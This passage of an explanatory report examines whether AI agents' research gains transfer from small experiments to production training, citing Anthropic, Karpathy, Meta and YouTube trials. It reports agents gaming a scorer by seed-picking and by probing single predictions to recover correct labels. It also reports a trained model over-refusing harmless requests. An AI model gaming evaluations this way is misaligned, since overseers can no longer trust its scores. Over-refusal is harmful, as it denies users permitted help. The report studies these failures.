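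The remaining tasks may also make up a much larger share of the work than of the task count. Suppose a team has 95 code changes that take an hour each and five faults that take 20 hours each. An agent that made all the changes and solved none of the faults would complete 95% of the tasks, but people would still have to do 100 of the 195 hours of work. The problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A were faults of this kind, few but very time-consuming, so an agent could write most of a laboratory's code without being able to solve them.

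## Whether results from small setups carry over to production training

Agents might speed up a laboratory's research without working in its production codebase. They could look for better training methods in short scripts, and engineers could then move the successful ones into the production system. This only helps if the methods still improve training there. Several experiments in 2026 give some idea of whether they do.

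When an improvement disappears, the cause may be:

- the method, if it depends on a quirk of the data or model that the agent used to develop it
- the model's scale, if a technique that helps a small model does little for a large one
- the integration work, if production code applies the method wrongly or too slowly, as a careless version of Muon would
- the measurement, if the original score left out something that matters in production, or if the production test is too noisy to detect a real gain

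Only the integration work depends directly on the codebase, so a failed transfer isn't in itself evidence that large codebases are the obstacle.

### From small Qwen models to Claude Sonnet 4

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model on the judgements of a weaker one. This stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred.

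The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The "best possible" score is the student's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.23. A student that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

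Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and got a best PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

Each agent had its own sandbox with helper functions for training and running models, working versions of the earlier methods, and a tool that scored its predictions. Agents could write any training code, and each run took less than two hours. They therefore had the same advantages as in a RE-Bench task, with little code to learn and a clear score to improve.

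The agents could also request scores as often as they liked, so 0.97 somewhat overstates their performance. An agent could try many random seeds and keep the one that happened to do best on the test data. Some agents worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected.

Results on new data are a fairer test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline. Another method, tested with the same models and setup, scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. This was because it relied on the student model's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

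The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure and a different set of chat preferences. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the more detailed account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the Qwen models. If that account is right, nobody has reported trying the 0.97 method in production.

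The 0.78 method corrects the teacher's labels by combining them with the untrained student's preferences. Suppose the teacher picks answer A and is right 70% of the time. If the student gives A only a 10% chance, the combined probability of A is:

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 21%

The method would therefore favour B. But if the student gives A a 48% chance, the same calculation gives 68%, and the method keeps the teacher's choice. On the production data, Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct many labels.

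Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they measured those preferences badly. They looked only at whether the model's next token would be A or B, without letting it reason first. That explanation is plausible but untested, because the trial changed the data, the model and the infrastructure at once. Running the method on the small Qwen models with the production data would show whether the data alone was enough to make it fail.

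The trial gives little reason to think integration was the problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say the idea translated "naturally enough in principle", and that they, not the agents, did the transfer. But they warn that a small experiment doesn't measure whether a method is efficient on the available hardware or compatible with existing infrastructure.

### Claude Sonnet 5 and an early version of Opus 4.8

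A second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), had more success with a production model. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 first tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), in open models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method they tried was a self-contained program that trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

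For all ten failures, the agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark they hadn't seen and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the methods didn't depend on one model size, although the largest model in that comparison had only 14 billion parameters.

The agents normally had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. This seems to have been important, because an agent with only one score to improve can easily produce a method that works for little else. When one team optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads), its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the figures were −11.9% and 2.0%, though on a third the method did almost as well as on the original.

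Chen and colleagues then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the results of an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, on Petri. Petri is a tool that tests a model in simulated adversarial conversations. The checkpoint had gone through some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual process.

In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap, the difference between the checkpoint's score and a perfect one. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%. If the checkpoint had scored 0.60 out of 1, for example, the agent would have reached 0.86 and the released version about 0.89.

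The agent could create training data but couldn't propose a new training method, so it could succeed without changing Anthropic's training code. Adding Muon, by contrast, requires changing how the code stores and combines matrices. The agent also worked on the target model from the start, so its solution never had to transfer from a small model to a large one. The result shows that an agent can improve a production model through a narrow interface, which is consistent with the failed trial on Sonnet 4.

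An experiment with a 2-billion-parameter model gives some idea of what this restriction may cost. Agents tried to reduce sycophancy with different amounts of freedom:

| What the agent could choose | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Public training data, with ordinary supervised training | 6.0% |
| Any permitted training data, with ordinary supervised training | 4.5% |
| Any permitted data, plus one technique that keeps the model close to a copy of itself | 18.7% |
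| Any permitted data and training method | 26.4% |

These are single runs, so small differences mean little, but changing the training method helped far more than changing the data. An agent with the same freedom on Opus 4.8 might have beaten 65%, but it would also have had to make its method work in Anthropic's training system, and that ability remains untested.

Anthropic describes the winning solution, which used about 2,400 examples, as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. That comparison overstates the solution's advantage, because the production procedure must handle many problems that the study didn't measure, and the agent optimised the same kind of audit that produced its final score. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

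Similar runs on larger open models show that a safety score can be misleading. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the agent's highest-scoring attempt got 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because the model had begun refusing more harmless requests, which made it less useful. The best attempt that passed every check scored 21.6.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

Karpathy's autoresearch experiment tested whether results carry over to a different scale, with almost no integration work. Fortune (2026) reports that he left a coding agent running for two days, and it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements to the training of a small language model. In the version Karpathy released, the agent edits one file, and each training run lasts five minutes on one GPU.

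Karpathy applied the 20 changes to a larger model, and it trained about 11% faster. Blockchain News' *Karpathy's Autoresearch Boosts Nanochat Training* (2026), citing his post, reports that the agent had worked on a model with a depth setting of 12 and that the larger one had a setting of 24. The time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

The methods still worked at a moderately larger scale, and the final test measured training time directly. But both models belong to Karpathy's nanochat project, so the changes didn't have to be adapted to a different codebase. Even within nanochat, some settings depend on model size. A batch of half a million tokens suited the model of depth 12, but doubling the batch size reduced the training time of a model of depth 26 by about 5%.

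The agent also needed some direction. In a Hacker News comment, Karpathy wrote that a second round reduced the time from 1.8 hours to 1.65 after he told the agent to look at modded-nanogpt, a related project. Prime Intellect saw the same limitation in about 10,000 runs of a similar task. Its agents were very good at tuning settings and combining methods but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed human records to keep improving.

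### Agents in production recommendation systems

Some companies have used agents to work on recommendation and search models that already serve users. These are not large language models, but the agents have to deal with production code, slow distributed training and a final test on real users.

*MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes a campaign at Meta to improve the model that suggests searches before a user starts typing. In each round, Claude Opus 4.8 researched possible changes and chose seven. Separate calls to Claude implemented them, and each changed version trained on 64 GPUs. An unchanged version trained alongside them to show how much results varied by chance. A typical run took about three and a half hours, including waiting and evaluation.

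Over 31 days, the agents completed 1,097 experiments and accepted 325 changes. The winning model then increased the number of searches by 0.23% in a test with real users, with a margin of error of 0.15 percentage points. Agents can therefore find changes that improve a production system in a live test.

The individual acceptances are weaker evidence. The agent kept a change if it lowered the prediction error by at least 0.0005 compared with the unchanged run. Li and colleagues based this threshold on the average difference between repeated runs. If those differences follow a normal distribution, about 21% of changes with no effect would pass by chance. In the campaign, 29.6% of changes passed. Li and colleagues treat the acceptances as search decisions. The total improvement was about 45 times the threshold, so chance doesn't explain the whole result.

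An earlier version of the system had a worse measurement problem. It optimised a click-prediction score that gave too much credit for easy cases where users were going straight to a known destination. Improvements on that score didn't reliably help real users. Engineers identified the problem and gave the agents a different objective.

The new objective still left out speed, and the winning model made suggestions appear more slowly. Meta's engineers had to weigh the delay against the extra searches.

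On production infrastructure, 1,252 runs finished, including the unchanged ones, and another 2,798 attempts failed or had to restart, mostly because of temporary infrastructure errors. Software resubmitted these jobs automatically, and they used only about a tenth of the total computing time. The share of agents' edits that were malformed fell from about a third in the earlier version to 0.8% after engineers replaced the full experiment history with shorter, structured notes and stricter output rules, though other parts of the system changed too.

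A similar system at YouTube provides rare direct evidence of how the amount of code affects an agent. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, found that an agent given the full codebase became overwhelmed by irrelevant material and began to hallucinate at about 400,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the size of scikit-learn. They divided the work among specialised agents, each of which typically improved about 10 lines in a model definition of about 1,000.

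This system has led to several launches at YouTube, so seeing only part of the code was enough for useful work. The agents used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models may handle more text. An agent that searches a repository and opens only a few files may also avoid the problem. But an agent that sees only the 1,000 lines can't find a fault that depends on code outside them.

Other companies leave a person in charge of the final step. The agent in *AutoLR* (2026) works alone until a change is ready for a launch review. In *AgenticRecTune* (2026), an agent proposes settings and writes the code for a live test, but a person must review the code before the test starts.

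### What each trial changed

The trials are easier to compare by looking at what changed between the agent's search and the final test:

| Trial | Model | Code | Final test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong method on Sonnet 4 | Much larger | Moved into production infrastructure | New preference data | No clear gain |
| Chen and colleagues' small-model methods | Up to 4.7 times larger | Same kind of training program | Unseen benchmark and audits | Gains carried over |
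| Sonnet 5 on Opus 4.8 | Same | Training method fixed | Same kind of audit | 65% of gap closed |
| Autoresearch | Twice the depth | Same project | Training time | 11% faster |
| Meta's search model | Same | Production from the start | Real users | 0.23% more searches |

Only the Sonnet 4 trial moved a method from research code into a production training system, and it covered a single method. The successes are consistent with agents doing well when they can search on the real system or something close to it. They provide almost no evidence about how often attempts to integrate a sound method fail.

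### Poor judgement with very little code

Agents can also fail at research when they have no large codebase to learn. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes an experiment in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for GPUs. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results.

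The agents handled all the engineering. They repaired GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers in which every result was reproducible. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with ideas much like the original authors' but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five hours.

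The projects failed despite better feedback. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human experts later found, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents added caveats instead of reconsidering their approach. Both projects ended with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and reviewers who had worked on the same questions may have preferred their own methods. They also knew that an AI had written the papers. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness produced nearly all the same failures.

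An agent has to judge which small results deserve a larger trial. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning ideas mostly failed on their small models, but thought they might work on more capable ones. An agent that gives up on an idea after one weak test could discard an improvement that would only have appeared at production scale, and the loss would not show up in any transfer experiment.
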